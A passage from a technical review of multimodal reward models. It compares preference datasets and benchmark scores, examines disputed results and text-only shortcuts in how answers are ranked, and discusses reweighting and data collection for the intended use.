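RLAIF-V, one of the five, includes questions as well as descriptions, though it is often treated as a hallucination dataset. *DistiLLM-2* (2025), a paper on training small models to imitate larger ones, gives its size as 83,132 pairs. In *RLAIF-V* (2024), Yu, Zhang and colleagues drew prompts from three question-answering datasets, including one about text in images, and from collections of photographs, film stills and landmarks. A typical question is "Is this a river?"

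RLAIF-V's labels are much narrower than its prompts because they only reflect factual accuracy. A language model splits each answer into factual claims, leaving out opinions, and a vision-language model checks every claim against the image. The answer with fewer rejected claims is chosen, and ties are discarded. The dataset therefore has no pairs in which both answers passed every check but one was more useful.

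The second dataset, MMPR, has about two million pairs. According to *DT2IT-MRM*, MMPR's preferences are based on whether the final answer was correct. The third dataset combines about 200,000 pairs from MM-RLHF, VLFeedback, RLHF-V and other sources. An earlier project assembled it to train R1-Reward, a generative reward model. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a scalar model trained on each dataset.

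| Test category (number of pairs) | RLAIF-V | MMPR | R1-Reward data |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench: hallucination (749) | 92.4 | 95.5 | 78.4 |
| VL-RewardBench: reasoning (317) | 55.4 | 60.7 | 68.6 |
| VL-RewardBench: general (181) | 71.7 | 80.0 | 79.8 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: general correctness (623) | 61.2 | 62.3 | 67.3 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: general preference (654) | 49.2 | 49.8 | 62.4 |
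| Multimodal RewardBench: knowledge (630) | 61.6 | 59.2 | 68.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: social bias (508) | 81.7 | 97.7 | 38.2 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: visual question answering (1,200) | 79.5 | 84.0 | 84.1 |

The RLAIF-V model ranked 92.4% of hallucination pairs correctly but only 49.2% of general preference pairs, no better than guessing. The labels are a better explanation for this gap than unfamiliar prompts. In every preference pair, both answers are correct or both are incorrect, so counting errors or checking the final answer often doesn't help. The R1-Reward data include human rankings that take helpfulness into account, and the model trained on them scored 62.4% on general preference. Unfamiliar prompts probably aren't the main reason because Yasunaga and colleagues built the preference category from 389 pairs of long captions and only 265 pairs of answers to other instructions.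 If the model had ranked 60% of the caption pairs correctly, it would have needed to rank about 33% of the other pairs correctly to score 49.2% overall.

The overlap between RLAIF-V and VL-RewardBench inflates the 92.4% somewhat. Even if all 326 shared items were hallucination items and the model had memorised every one, it would still have ranked about 87% of the other 423 hallucination items correctly. Those 423 come from POVID and RLHF-V, so even this lower figure mostly measures transfer from one hallucination dataset to others.

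The social-bias category has a large effect on the overall scores. It includes questions such as whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, where the right answer is that the picture doesn't show it. MMPR's published overall score on Multimodal RewardBench is 69.8%, compared with 67.9% for the R1-Reward data. Without the social-bias pairs, the R1-Reward data would lead 71.5% to 64.8%.

Data about instructions can also be too narrow. MMIF's 22,000 pairs cover instruction following in the narrow sense of obeying explicit constraints. The model trained on them scored 43.2% on VL-RewardBench and 37.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, both worse than guessing. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suspect that the data lacks variety or is of poor quality. Neither benchmark has a separate category for constraints, so the model may have learned to judge those well, but it clearly didn't learn to judge answers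 in general.

No dataset helped much with coding, where the model compares Python code for charts or LaTeX source for screenshots. The model scored 41.8% when trained on MMPR and 57.2% when trained on the R1-Reward data. With the text-only datasets that have published category scores, it scored between 44.0% and 53.4%. The 57.2% may be too high, because another table in *BaseReward* gives 49.3% for a scalar model trained on the same data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that specialised tasks need their own training data.

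### Comparing datasets at equal size

The *BaseReward* datasets range from 22,000 to two million pairs, so size could account for some of the differences in results. *DT2IT-MRM* controlled for size by training a model on each of four public datasets and another on the same number of its own question-and-instruction pairs. In the table, scores for the models trained on its own pairs are in brackets. The last column pools all 6,128 test pairs.

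| Public dataset and size | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF, 50,000 | 51.2 (75.9) | 75.7 (78.0) | 94.7 (77.1) | 71.2 (77.5) |
| RLAIF-V, 83,000 | 77.9 (76.3) | 71.9 (79.1) | 72.4 (76.5) | 73.2 (78.5) |
| VLFeedback, 317,000 | 63.4 (77.9) | 74.9 (79.1) | 81.8 (80.6) | 72.7 (78.9) |
| MMPR, 337,000 | 70.9 (77.7) | 64.4 (78.8) | 73.5 (81.2) | 65.9 (78.7) |

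MM-RLHF has by far the largest advantage on familiar data. The model trained on it beat the one trained on the *DT2IT-MRM* pairs by 17.6 points on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which is drawn from MM-RLHF, but trailed it by 24.7 on VL-RewardBench and 2.3 on Multimodal RewardBench. By the formula above, MM-RLHF's corrected transfer gap is 42.3 points on VL-RewardBench and 19.9 on Multimodal RewardBench. A developer who tested only on MM-RLHF-RewardBench would have picked the MM-RLHF model, which is close to chance on VL-RewardBench's hard cases.

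RLAIF-V also led on the benchmark closest to it, but by only 1.6 points, or about 20 items. If the training set still contained the 326 overlapping items, they could easily explain that lead. VLFeedback's lead on MM-RLHF-RewardBench is two pairs.

*VLFeedback* (2024) shows that varied prompts aren't enough. Its prompts include requests for descriptions, reasoning and conversation, samples from a wide range of academic tasks, misleading questions, and attempts to provoke unsafe answers. With 317,000 pairs, it trailed the *DT2IT-MRM* data by 14.5 points on VL-RewardBench and 4.2 on Multimodal RewardBench. VLFeedback's labels came from GPT-4V, a much older model than *DT2IT-MRM*'s GPT-5.2, and GPT-4V had no reference answers. The prompts and the answers being compared also differ, so we can't tell from matching the sizes which difference matters most. Relabelling VLFeedback with GPT-5.2 and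 the same instructions would isolate part of the effect of the labels.

The bracketed figures also show that size mattered little for this dataset. Increasing it from 50,000 to 337,000 pairs raised pooled accuracy from 77.5% to 78.7%, while datasets of equal size differed by 5 to 13 points.

### How precise the scores are

A benchmark's margin of error shrinks as accuracy moves away from 50%. For accuracy p on n independent pairs, the 95% margin is approximately:

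1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 1.1 points for Multimodal RewardBench, 2.2 for VL-RewardBench and 6.0 for MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The margin for MM-RLHF-RewardBench is wider in practice because its pairs share prompts. Nearly all published Acc+ scores are multiples of 1/46, so its 170 pairs seem to come from about 46 prompts. If results for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the margin would grow from 6 points to about 8. Acc+ is calculated over prompts instead of pairs, so its margin is more than 11 points at 80%.

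When two models are tested on the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Let n be the total number of pairs, b the number only the first model ranks correctly, and c the number only the second does. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, the *BaseReward* model ranked 156 pairs correctly and the *DT2IT-MRM* model 152. If they disagreed on 16 pairs, split 10 to 6, the difference would be 2.4 points with a standard error of 2.4, which is weak evidence that the *BaseReward* model is better.

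This calculation requires each model's result on every pair, but benchmark papers often publish only overall scores. Li, Fan and colleagues therefore had to treat their scores and GPT-4o's as coming from separate samples. Their largest model led GPT-4o by 73.3% to 72.8% on Multimodal RewardBench, and they estimate that confirming a lead of this size would take 13 times as many pairs.

Training adds variation that these formulas leave out. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared several designs for the small network that turns the model's internal state into a score. With the same training data, a two-layer version scored 79.7% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination category and a three-layer version 67.2%. Before attributing a gap of this size to a difference between two datasets, a developer should repeat the training with different random seeds and at least one other design.

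A reward model's overall score also depends on how the benchmark results are averaged. *DT2IT-MRM* reports 80.5% accuracy for its best model when it pools all the test pairs, but 84.1% when it averages the three benchmark scores. Averaging the scores gives each pair in MM-RLHF-RewardBench about 28 times the weight of a pair in Multimodal RewardBench. The model's lead over *BaseReward* is 5.3 points with pooling and 1.9 with averaged scores.

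The choice between a plain and a weighted average can reverse a ranking. *BaseReward* calculates its overall VL-RewardBench scores for single datasets as plain averages of the three categories, which puts the R1-Reward data ahead of RLAIF-V, 75.6% to 73.2%. Weighting the categories by their number of pairs puts RLAIF-V ahead, 80.0% to 76.1%, because most of the pairs concern hallucination. Li, Wei and colleagues recommend the plain average for this reason.

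Neither average is likely to match the target distribution, so a developer should choose weights that fit the intended use. Suppose that short visual questions make up 30% of an application's comparisons, and that the rest are split equally between pairs with one wrong answer and pairs in which both answers are equally correct. Weighting the corresponding Multimodal RewardBench categories in these proportions gives an expected accuracy of 64.4% for the MMPR model and 70.6% for the R1-Reward-data model, although the MMPR model has the higher published overall score. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how closely the benchmark's categories match the application's requests.

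### Answer order and disputed results

The order of the answers can't affect a scalar reward model, but a generative judge may favour whichever answer comes first. Suppose a judge picks the first answer on 40% of pairs regardless of quality and ranks 70% of the rest correctly. Its accuracy is 82% if the better answer always comes first, 42% if it always comes second, and 62% if the order is random.

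Benchmarks handle bias from answer order in different ways. Yasunaga and colleagues shuffled the answers once when they built their dataset. Li, Wei and colleagues ask for five judgements of each pair, with the answers in random order, and take the majority verdict. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* criticises two other benchmarks for relying on a single judgement, which leaves them open to this bias.

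The most serious dispute over reported scores concerns R1-Reward. According to *DT2IT-MRM*, its original evaluation always put the correct answer first. The paper also alleges that the code for reading verdicts was unreliable, and that the model often fell into repetitive loops from which the code couldn't extract a verdict. *DT2IT-MRM* tested the released model again and got much lower scores:

| R1-Reward | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
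|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 71.9 | 82.2 | 80.6 |
| Re-tested | 50.8 | 53.0 | 47.7 |

A model that judges fairly well could still score near 50% if the re-test counted missing verdicts as errors, so the new scores don't mean that the model judges at random. *DT2IT-MRM* doesn't say how much of the drop comes from answer order and how much from missing verdicts. *BaseReward*, which has the same first author as R1-Reward, had already acknowledged that R1-Reward was highly sensitive to answer order and prompt wording. The dispute doesn't affect the results for scalar models trained on the R1-Reward data.

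*DT2IT-MRM* also objects that *BaseReward*'s category scores on VL-RewardBench are inconsistent with its overall accuracy, and the arithmetic supports this. *BaseReward*'s final model, trained on seven datasets together, scored 68.6% on general prompts, 92.2% on hallucination and 81.8% on reasoning. Weighted by the number of pairs, these scores imply an overall accuracy of about 86%, but the paper reports 82.2%. If the category scores are right, the model beats *DT2IT-MRM*'s 83.5%. If the overall score is right, at least one category score is too high. *DT2IT-MRM* says that nobody can reproduce the work to find out, because the model isn't public and some of the training data is unavailable.

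The single-dataset experiments contain a similar error. The R1-Reward data scores 61.7% on Multimodal RewardBench in one table and 67.9% in another, and the category scores support the second figure. MMIF's 37.0% comes from the first table, and there are no category scores to check it against. The main result for RLAIF-V is better supported. *DT2IT-MRM* used a different pretrained model, and RLAIF-V again did best on VL-RewardBench and fell behind on Multimodal RewardBench.

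Papers can report different scores for the same public model without any obvious mistake. *DT2IT-MRM* lists InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward at 84.7% on VL-RewardBench's general category and 62.5% on hallucination, while *Learning What Matters* lists it at 80.1% and 65.3%. The overall scores, 65.8% and 66.2%, are almost the same. Running every model through the same evaluation code avoids having to guess why the scores differ.

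### The best published scores

*DT2IT-MRM*'s April 2026 comparison has the strongest undisputed results. The newest general-purpose model it includes is GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

| Model | VL-RewardBench (general category) | Multimodal RewardBench (general preference) | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DT2IT-MRM* | 83.5 (63.0) | 79.3 (71.6) | 89.4 |
| *BaseReward*, single model | 82.2, disputed (68.6) | 72.8 (65.0) | 91.8 |
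| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1 (66.0) | 74.4 (68.5) | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.2 as a judge | 70.2 (52.5) | 75.3 (57.5) | 68.2 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward | 65.8 (84.7) | 66.6 (64.2) | 71.2 |

Two *BaseReward* models voting together scored slightly higher than one, with 84.4% on VL-RewardBench and 92.9% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, though the first figure has the same inconsistency as the single model's. The model with the lowest overall VL-RewardBench score in this table has the highest score in the benchmark's general category, by 16 points. *DT2IT-MRM*'s model leads on Multimodal RewardBench but scores only 52.6% on coding, which the paper attributes to a lack of code in its preference data.

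## Finding and reducing text-only shortcuts

The chosen and rejected answers in a preference dataset often come from different processes, which can leave differences in wording that a reward model can use without looking at the image. In RLHF-V, people made the chosen answers by correcting errors in a model's answers. In POVID, GPT-4V made the rejected answers by adding errors to correct ones. The chosen answers in MM-RLHF often come from the stronger models, according to *DT2IT-MRM*, so a reward model can guess many labels by recognising a strong model's style. Sampling both answers from one model largely avoids this clue.

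### Ranking answers without the image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how far reward models depend on wording in *The Devil Is in the Details*. They trained three scalar reward models, each on a different dataset, starting from the open vision-language model InternVL2-8B. They tested every model on held-out prompts from all three datasets, and no image appeared in both training and test data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

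| Training data (number of prompts) | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback (79,258) | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID (16,336) | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V (5,265) | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The models averaged 91.4% on the dataset they had trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID ranked every held-out POVID pair correctly, but on RLHF-V it did no better than guessing.

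The amount of data doesn't explain POVID's poor transfer. When Li, Wen and colleagues cut VLFeedback to 3,000 prompts, its average on the other two datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%, compared with 53.9% for POVID. At four answers per prompt, those 3,000 prompts yield at most 18,000 pairs, about as many as POVID has. RLHF-V averaged 71.3% on the other datasets, but its size is less comparable because it has only 5,265 pairs.

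They then removed the images from training, from testing, or from both, and tested each model on its own source:

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

Models that never received an image performed almost as well as models that always received one. The last row is the most worrying because those models had the images during training and still learned to rank answers mostly by their wording.

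A reward model can reach high accuracy without images for good reasons. For example, it should learn that an answer that contradicts itself is worse than a coherent one, whatever the picture shows. But that preference would carry over to other datasets, and the text-only models did poorly on data from other sources, so much of what they had learned was a text-only shortcut.

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) offer a reason why a reward model trained with images still uses the shortcut when it could in principle ignore it. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit 99% of the time. A classifier trained to recognise the digit scored only 50.3% when colour no longer predicted it, compared with 96.4% for one trained on unbiased data. A classifier trained to recognise the colour scored 99.97%, so the equally strong link to the digit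 did not hurt it. They concluded that a misleading clue causes trouble when it is easier to learn than the intended feature, and that the network then learns the clue first.

Li, Wen and colleagues think wording has this advantage over images because an image contains far more fine detail for the model to extract. They tested this by dividing each image into more tiles, which makes small details easier to see. Transfer improved somewhat for the POVID and RLHF-V models, but going from six tiles to twelve barely reduced their dependence on text. The researchers had also frozen the image encoder, so training could not improve the visual features.

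The problem also appears when there is no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a vision-language model on preference pairs, using changes in the probabilities of its answers as an implicit reward. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The two versions got similar scores on the hallucination test MMHal-Bench.

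### Length and edited answers

Length is the easiest clue to check. The chosen answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 31.5% of POVID's. Always preferring the longer answer would therefore score only about 32% on POVID. The RLHF-V model scored 75.0% there, so it must have learned more than length.

Li, Wen and colleagues checked this by removing test pairs until neither the chosen nor the rejected answers had a length advantage. The text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly, so balancing answer lengths still leaves other clues that are harder to see.

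Balancing can also introduce the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of text-only reward models, found that models trained on data curated against verbosity sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a longer correct one. A test for length bias therefore needs pairs in which the correct answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter, as in the benchmark from *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026). Its hardest cases pair a bare correct answer with a long, well-organised but wrong chain of reasoning.

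POVID contains examples of the less visible clues. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) used about 17,000 existing answers as the chosen side. They asked GPT-4V to rewrite each one with plausible errors, such as a wrong attribute, a wrong relationship or an object that often accompanies the ones in the picture. In one example, the original answer describes two men in a small boat with a television on board. The rewrite keeps most of the sentences and adds fishing poles in three places. In another, the question is whether a person is standing next to water. The rewrite puts the person on an ice field and adds a few irrelevant buildings in the distance.

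A model can learn from such pairs that extra, irrelevant description marks the rejected answer, a pattern Li, Wen and colleagues found in POVID. When they slightly reworded both answers in one pair, neither the standard model nor the text-only model preferred the correct answer. Learning to reject added description may also explain the POVID model's 47.8% on RLHF-V, where the chosen answer is usually longer. *DT2IT-MRM* gives the same explanation for error-injected data in general, that the reward model learns how edited answers differ from originals.

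Li, Fan and colleagues changed only one fact in each caption they edited, which leaves fewer clues in the text. But even a one-word edit can be recognisable from the text alone if it produces an unlikely phrase, such as "blue grass", so this kind of data needs a text-only test too.

### Measuring dependence on the shortcut

Accuracy without images on the training source shows that a clue exists. To measure how much the clue affects judgements elsewhere, Li, Wen and colleagues use a text-only twin, a reward model with the same starting weights and the same training pairs but no images. They run the twin on a test set from another source and divide the pairs by whether the twin ranks them correctly. Shortcut-failure degradation is the difference in the standard model's accuracy between the two groups:

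degradation = accuracy where the twin is right − accuracy where the twin is wrong

Suppose a test set has 400 pairs and the text-only twin ranks 240 of them correctly. If the standard model ranks 204 of those 240 correctly (85%) and 72 of the other 160 (45%), its degradation is 40 points. Its overall accuracy, 69%, doesn't show that it does worse than chance when the wording is misleading. With only 400 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the degradation is about 9 points.

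Across the six combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, degradation ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

Some of this difference could have other causes. If a test label is wrong, two good models will both appear to fail on that pair, which raises the degradation even if neither uses a shortcut. The size of this effect depends on how accurate the text-only twin is. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the two models make independent errors. If both models identify the truly better answer 90% of the time, wrong labels alone produce a degradation of 39 points. If the twin does so only 60% of the time and the standard model 75%, they produce about 4 points. The text-only models were weak on unfamiliar data, so label errors probably explain only a small part of the 39.5 points. Some pairs may also be hard for both models for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, and the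 measure can't distinguish this from shortcut use.

A developer can run the same control on any preference dataset:

1. Split the data so that no image appears in both the training and test sets.
2. Train a standard reward model and a text-only twin with identical settings.
3. Test both on the held-out data without images, and test the standard model with images as well.
4. Test both on a dataset made in a different way, and calculate the degradation.

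If the text-only twin scores near 50% on held-out data, the wording contains little that predicts the labels. If it scores nearly as well as the standard model, the held-out score provides almost no evidence about whether the standard model can check an answer against an image. A low score from the standard model without images is weaker evidence, because a model that has always received images may handle their absence badly. Comparing the twin with a rule that always picks the longer answer shows how much of its success could come from length.

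Benchmarks need the same check. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models as judges on two benchmarks, with and without the images. Without them, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 57.9% on VL-RewardBench and from 66.5% to 65.5% on MLLM-as-a-Judge. None of the six models lost more than about 4 points on either benchmark, and two did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without images.

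Zou and colleagues traced much of the problem to a preference for informative answers, meaning those with more explanation, context or examples. They had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of pairs when people preferred the more informative answer and on 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59.0 points. The gap was still 44.6 points when the answers were of similar length. GPT-4o both sorted and judged the pairs, which may have widened its gap, but Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Gemini 2.5 Flash also had gaps, of 52.9 and 40.6 points.

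These judges were not trained on POVID or RLHF-V for the experiment, so cleaning one preference dataset might not remove the bias. The bias was also hidden in the benchmark, because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of the pairs. When Zou and colleagues raised that share to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

### Weighting pairs by the twin's loss

Li, Wen and colleagues also use the twin to reduce the shortcut. They train it alongside the main reward model and multiply the main model's loss on each pair by a weight:

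w = L_text / (L_main + L_text)

L_text is the twin's Bradley-Terry loss on the pair, and L_main is the main model's. Suppose the main model's loss is 0.2, which means it gives the chosen answer an 82% chance of being better. If the twin's loss is 0.9, it gives the chosen answer only a 41% chance, and the weight is 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82. If the twin's loss is 0.05, it gives the chosen answer a 95% chance, and the weight is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20. The pair that the text-only twin gets wrong therefore has about four times the weight of the pair it gets right. The weights change as the two models learn, but training treats them as constants at each step so that the main model can't lower its loss by changing them.

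Li, Wen and colleagues justify the formula with a calculation about averages. Let ρ be the share of the twin's uncertainty about the labels that the image removes. If both models are well trained, the main model's average loss is (1 − ρ) times the twin's, and substituting this into the formula gives:

w ≈ 1 / (2 − ρ)

The weight is 0.5 when the image adds nothing and 1 when it settles the question completely. It can fall below 0.5 on a single pair, as in the second example, when the twin is more confident than the main model.

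The formula comes from Nam and colleagues, who trained one classifier to exaggerate the easy pattern and used its losses to weight the training examples for a second classifier. On coloured digits, where the colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, this raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. Their method has to infer the misleading pattern from what the network learns early. Withholding the image from the twin is more direct, because anything the twin learns must come from the text.

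With the weights, average accuracy on the two unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training source fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Degradation fell in all six combinations. Transfer also improved in smaller versions of InternVL2, by 6.4 points with two billion parameters and 6.8 with four billion, compared with 10.4 in the main experiment. The same models were better at choosing among 64 sampled answers. The method requires training a second model, but the developer discards it afterwards, so scoring answers takes no more compute than before.

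The small loss on familiar data would be expected if the model stopped using clues that work only there. It could also mean that the model learned less from pairs in which the text legitimately shows which answer is better, since the formula reduces the weight of those pairs too. The published averages don't separate the two effects.

### Wrong labels and missing tasks

A high text-only loss can mean that judging the pair requires the image, or that the label is wrong. Suppose a pair has a wrong label and both models have a loss of 2.0 on it. Its weight is 0.5, two and a half times that of the easy pair above. If the main model then starts to memorise the wrong label and its loss drops to 0.5, the weight rises to 0.8, which reinforces the mistake.

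In *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, Ahn and Yun (2022) found that this happens in image classification. They added random label errors to biased datasets and tested several methods that emphasise difficult examples, including the one with this formula. As the share of wrong labels grew, those methods did worse than ordinary training. Their weights failed to separate correctly labelled examples that contradict the shortcut from examples with wrong labels. Filtering out suspected label errors beforehand didn't solve the problem, because the usual filters also discarded many examples that contradict the shortcut.

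Ahn and Yun instead weight examples by how uncertain the biased model is, ignoring the label, and deal with wrong labels afterwards. On coloured digits, with 1% of examples contradicting the shortcut and 10% of labels corrupted, their full method raised accuracy from 39.2% to 91.8%. The method might work less well on preference pairs. If misleading wording makes the twin confident in the wrong answer, the pair gets little weight, even though the reward model needs pairs like it. The twin may give the same output on a mislabelled pair, so telling the two apart requires checking the image.

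Li, Wen and colleagues didn't test deliberately corrupted labels. Their gains show that label errors in these three datasets weren't severe enough to cancel the benefit on average, but this may not hold for noisier data. Having people check a sample of the highest-weighted pairs before training is a sensible precaution. If a tenth of the pairs have a weight of 0.82 and the rest 0.20, that tenth accounts for 31% of the total weight, so errors there have about three times the effect they would in ordinary training.

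Reweighting also can't add kinds of examples that the dataset lacks, such as chart questions. POVID has a related problem, because very few of its pairs seem to contradict the shortcut. Its text-only model ranked 99.5% of held-out pairs correctly. The three datasets in the experiment all concentrate on questions about images and captions, so the 78.5% accuracy is evidence of better transfer between ways of building such data. It doesn't show how the reward model would judge mathematics, documents or code, and it is still almost 12 points below accuracy on familiar data.

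### Changing the pairs or the judging procedure

Another approach is to build pairs that differ only in the image, so the model can't rank them from the text alone. Wang and colleagues keep the question and answer fixed and pair the original image with a version that contains less visual information. A random crop covering less than 20% of the original worked best. They add these pairs to the ordinary ones, along with a term that stops the probability of the chosen answer from falling. With this combination, Bunny scored 2.96 on MMHal-Bench, compared with 2.28 for ordinary DPO, and its hallucination rate was 42% instead of 56%. A separate reward model trained this way could still take a shortcut by learning to recognise crops, so the altered images need checking as well.

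*Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) has the vision-language model answer without the image and uses the result as an additional rejected answer. This penalises guessing. But a guess is sometimes correct, and answers written without the image may have a recognisable style, which would give the reward model a new text-only shortcut.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests for dependence on style by rewriting the chosen answer with simple rules that alter its formatting, verbosity or tone but keep the content. If the rewrite substantially changes the reward model's preference, the method reduces the pair's weight. With a four-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark for text reward models, rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. Updating the weights throughout training raised overall accuracy from 69.0% to 73.1%, but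 calculating them once before training lowered it to 66.4%. Liu and colleagues haven't tested the method on multimodal reward models.

Zou and colleagues' method, BIRCH, changes how a generative judge compares answers without changing the model. The judge corrects both answers against the image, merges the corrections into one reference text, and then compares the original answers with that text. GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. On the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, it rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance. BIRCH roughly doubled the time per comparison, and the gains were smaller for models that were worse at spotting errors in the image.

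Removing one clue can also make another more important. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a text-only language model against a reward model. The answers became shorter, but the language model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, which did not happen without the penalty. They prove that accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons can't show whether a bias has gone or has moved to another feature, even if every label is correct. They recommend also testing on answers from a model selected or trained with the new reward, and tracking length, confidence and flattery together. A developer of a multimodal reward model could add the text-only control to these checks and repeat it after each attempt to remove a shortcut.

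## Collecting prompts, answers and labels for the intended use

To fill the gaps in a preference dataset, a developer has to collect new pairs and pay for their images, answers and labels. The developer first needs to know what the reward model will have to judge and how much of that the existing data covers.

### Describing the target and auditing the data

The best evidence about the target distribution is a log of real requests. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) collected 230,000 conversations for *VisionArena* from Chatbot Arena, a website where people use AI models for free. They turned 50,000 of the English conversations into vectors with CLIP, grouped similar ones and had GPT-4o summarise each group. They used these groups to define eight overlapping categories, such as captioning, homework, diagrams and reading text in images. Gemini 1.5 Flash then assigned every prompt to these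 categories based on its image and text.

For a reward model, the description should cover at least the task, image type, answer length and difficulty. One way to measure difficulty is to sample several answers from the vision-language model and count how many are correct. Six tasks, five image types, three lengths and three levels of difficulty make 270 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 pairs would average about 37 pairs per combination. Most developers will have to match the total for each attribute and check only the most important combinations, since a dataset can have the right shares of charts and long answers but no long answers about charts.

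The audit tags the existing preference data using the same categories and the same tagging model. For example, *Learning What Matters* pooled seven public datasets, including VLFeedback, RLAIF-V, MM-RLHF and WildVision, and used three vision-language models to tag each pair with the three most relevant of 21 skills. The paper reports each skill's share of all tags. Each pair has three different tags, so multiplying that share by three gives the share of pairs that involve the skill.

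| Skill | Share of tags | Share of pairs | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects | 16.7% | 50% | 161,000 |
| Attributes of a single object | 15.1% | 45% | 146,000 |
| Diagram reasoning | 3.2% | 10% | 31,000 |
| Numeric calculation | 1.1% | 3% | 11,000 |
| Geometry | 0.4% | 1% | 4,000 |
| Code and sequences | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1,000 |

Of the 321,000 pairs left after filtering, half involve finding objects and about one in 300 involves code, which fits the weak coding scores of models trained on such data. The filtering removed pairs on which the paper's three judges disagreed with each other or with the original label, so tasks that are hard for the judges are probably rarer in the table than in the raw data.

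An audit can only find gaps in the categories it checks. The list of 21 skills omits reading text in images, which Chou and colleagues found was required by most of the questions in their log. It also omits creative writing and following format constraints. Taking the categories from the target log and applying them to the training data is safer than doing the reverse.

Small audits can also miss rare tasks. If a task makes up 0.1% of a dataset, a random sample of 1,000 pairs has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it.

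### When collecting beats reweighting

Suppose a developer has 10,000 training pairs, of which 90% are descriptions and 10% are questions, but the reward model's actual work will be 20% descriptions and 80% questions. The usual correction multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight:

w = share in the target / share in the training data

The weight is 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.22 for a description and 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 for a question. With these weights, the average loss reflects the target mix, but 1,000 question pairs now carry 80% of the total weight, and so do any wrong labels among them. The effective sample size is a standard estimate of what this costs:

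n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / (9,000 × 0.22² + 1,000 × 8²) ≈ 1,550

If the loss varies as much among descriptions as among questions, the weighted average is about as noisy as an average over only 1,550 pairs collected at the target mix (310 descriptions and 1,240 questions).

By the same formula, another 1,000 questions would roughly double the effective size, to about 3,080, while another 1,000 descriptions would raise it by only one pair. No number of descriptions could raise it above 1,563. The whole budget should therefore go on questions, unless they cost vastly more than descriptions.

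The formula ignores anything that descriptions teach about questions, so it undervalues descriptions when some skills carry over, as checking colours probably does. It may also overstate the benefit of weighting pairs when the network is large. Once the network ranks a pair correctly and confidently, that pair barely changes the network's weights, even when it counts eight times as much.

Importance weighting can't correct for a task with no training examples, because the weight would require dividing by zero. A very small share of examples can be almost as unhelpful. *VLFeedback* included 2,127 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, or 2.6% of its total. Training Qwen-VL-Chat on the whole dataset with DPO produced no significant change in safety, which the paper attributes to how sparse these prompts were. Training on the unsafe prompts alone raised the average safety score from 5.71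 to 7.19, so their preference pairs did contain a useful signal.

### Choosing prompts and images

Developers can most easily get prompts from existing instruction-tuning datasets. *VLFeedback* took 82,385 prompts from ten such datasets, and two of them, SVIT and LLaVA, supply 52%. ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote the requests in both from text descriptions of images, so the requests tend to concern things the descriptions mention. Another 17% of the prompts are about images containing text, and 10% are medical or biomedical, a much larger share than in most general datasets. The dataset with the widest range of academic tasks contributes only 687 prompts, because *VLFeedback* sampled at most 20 per task.

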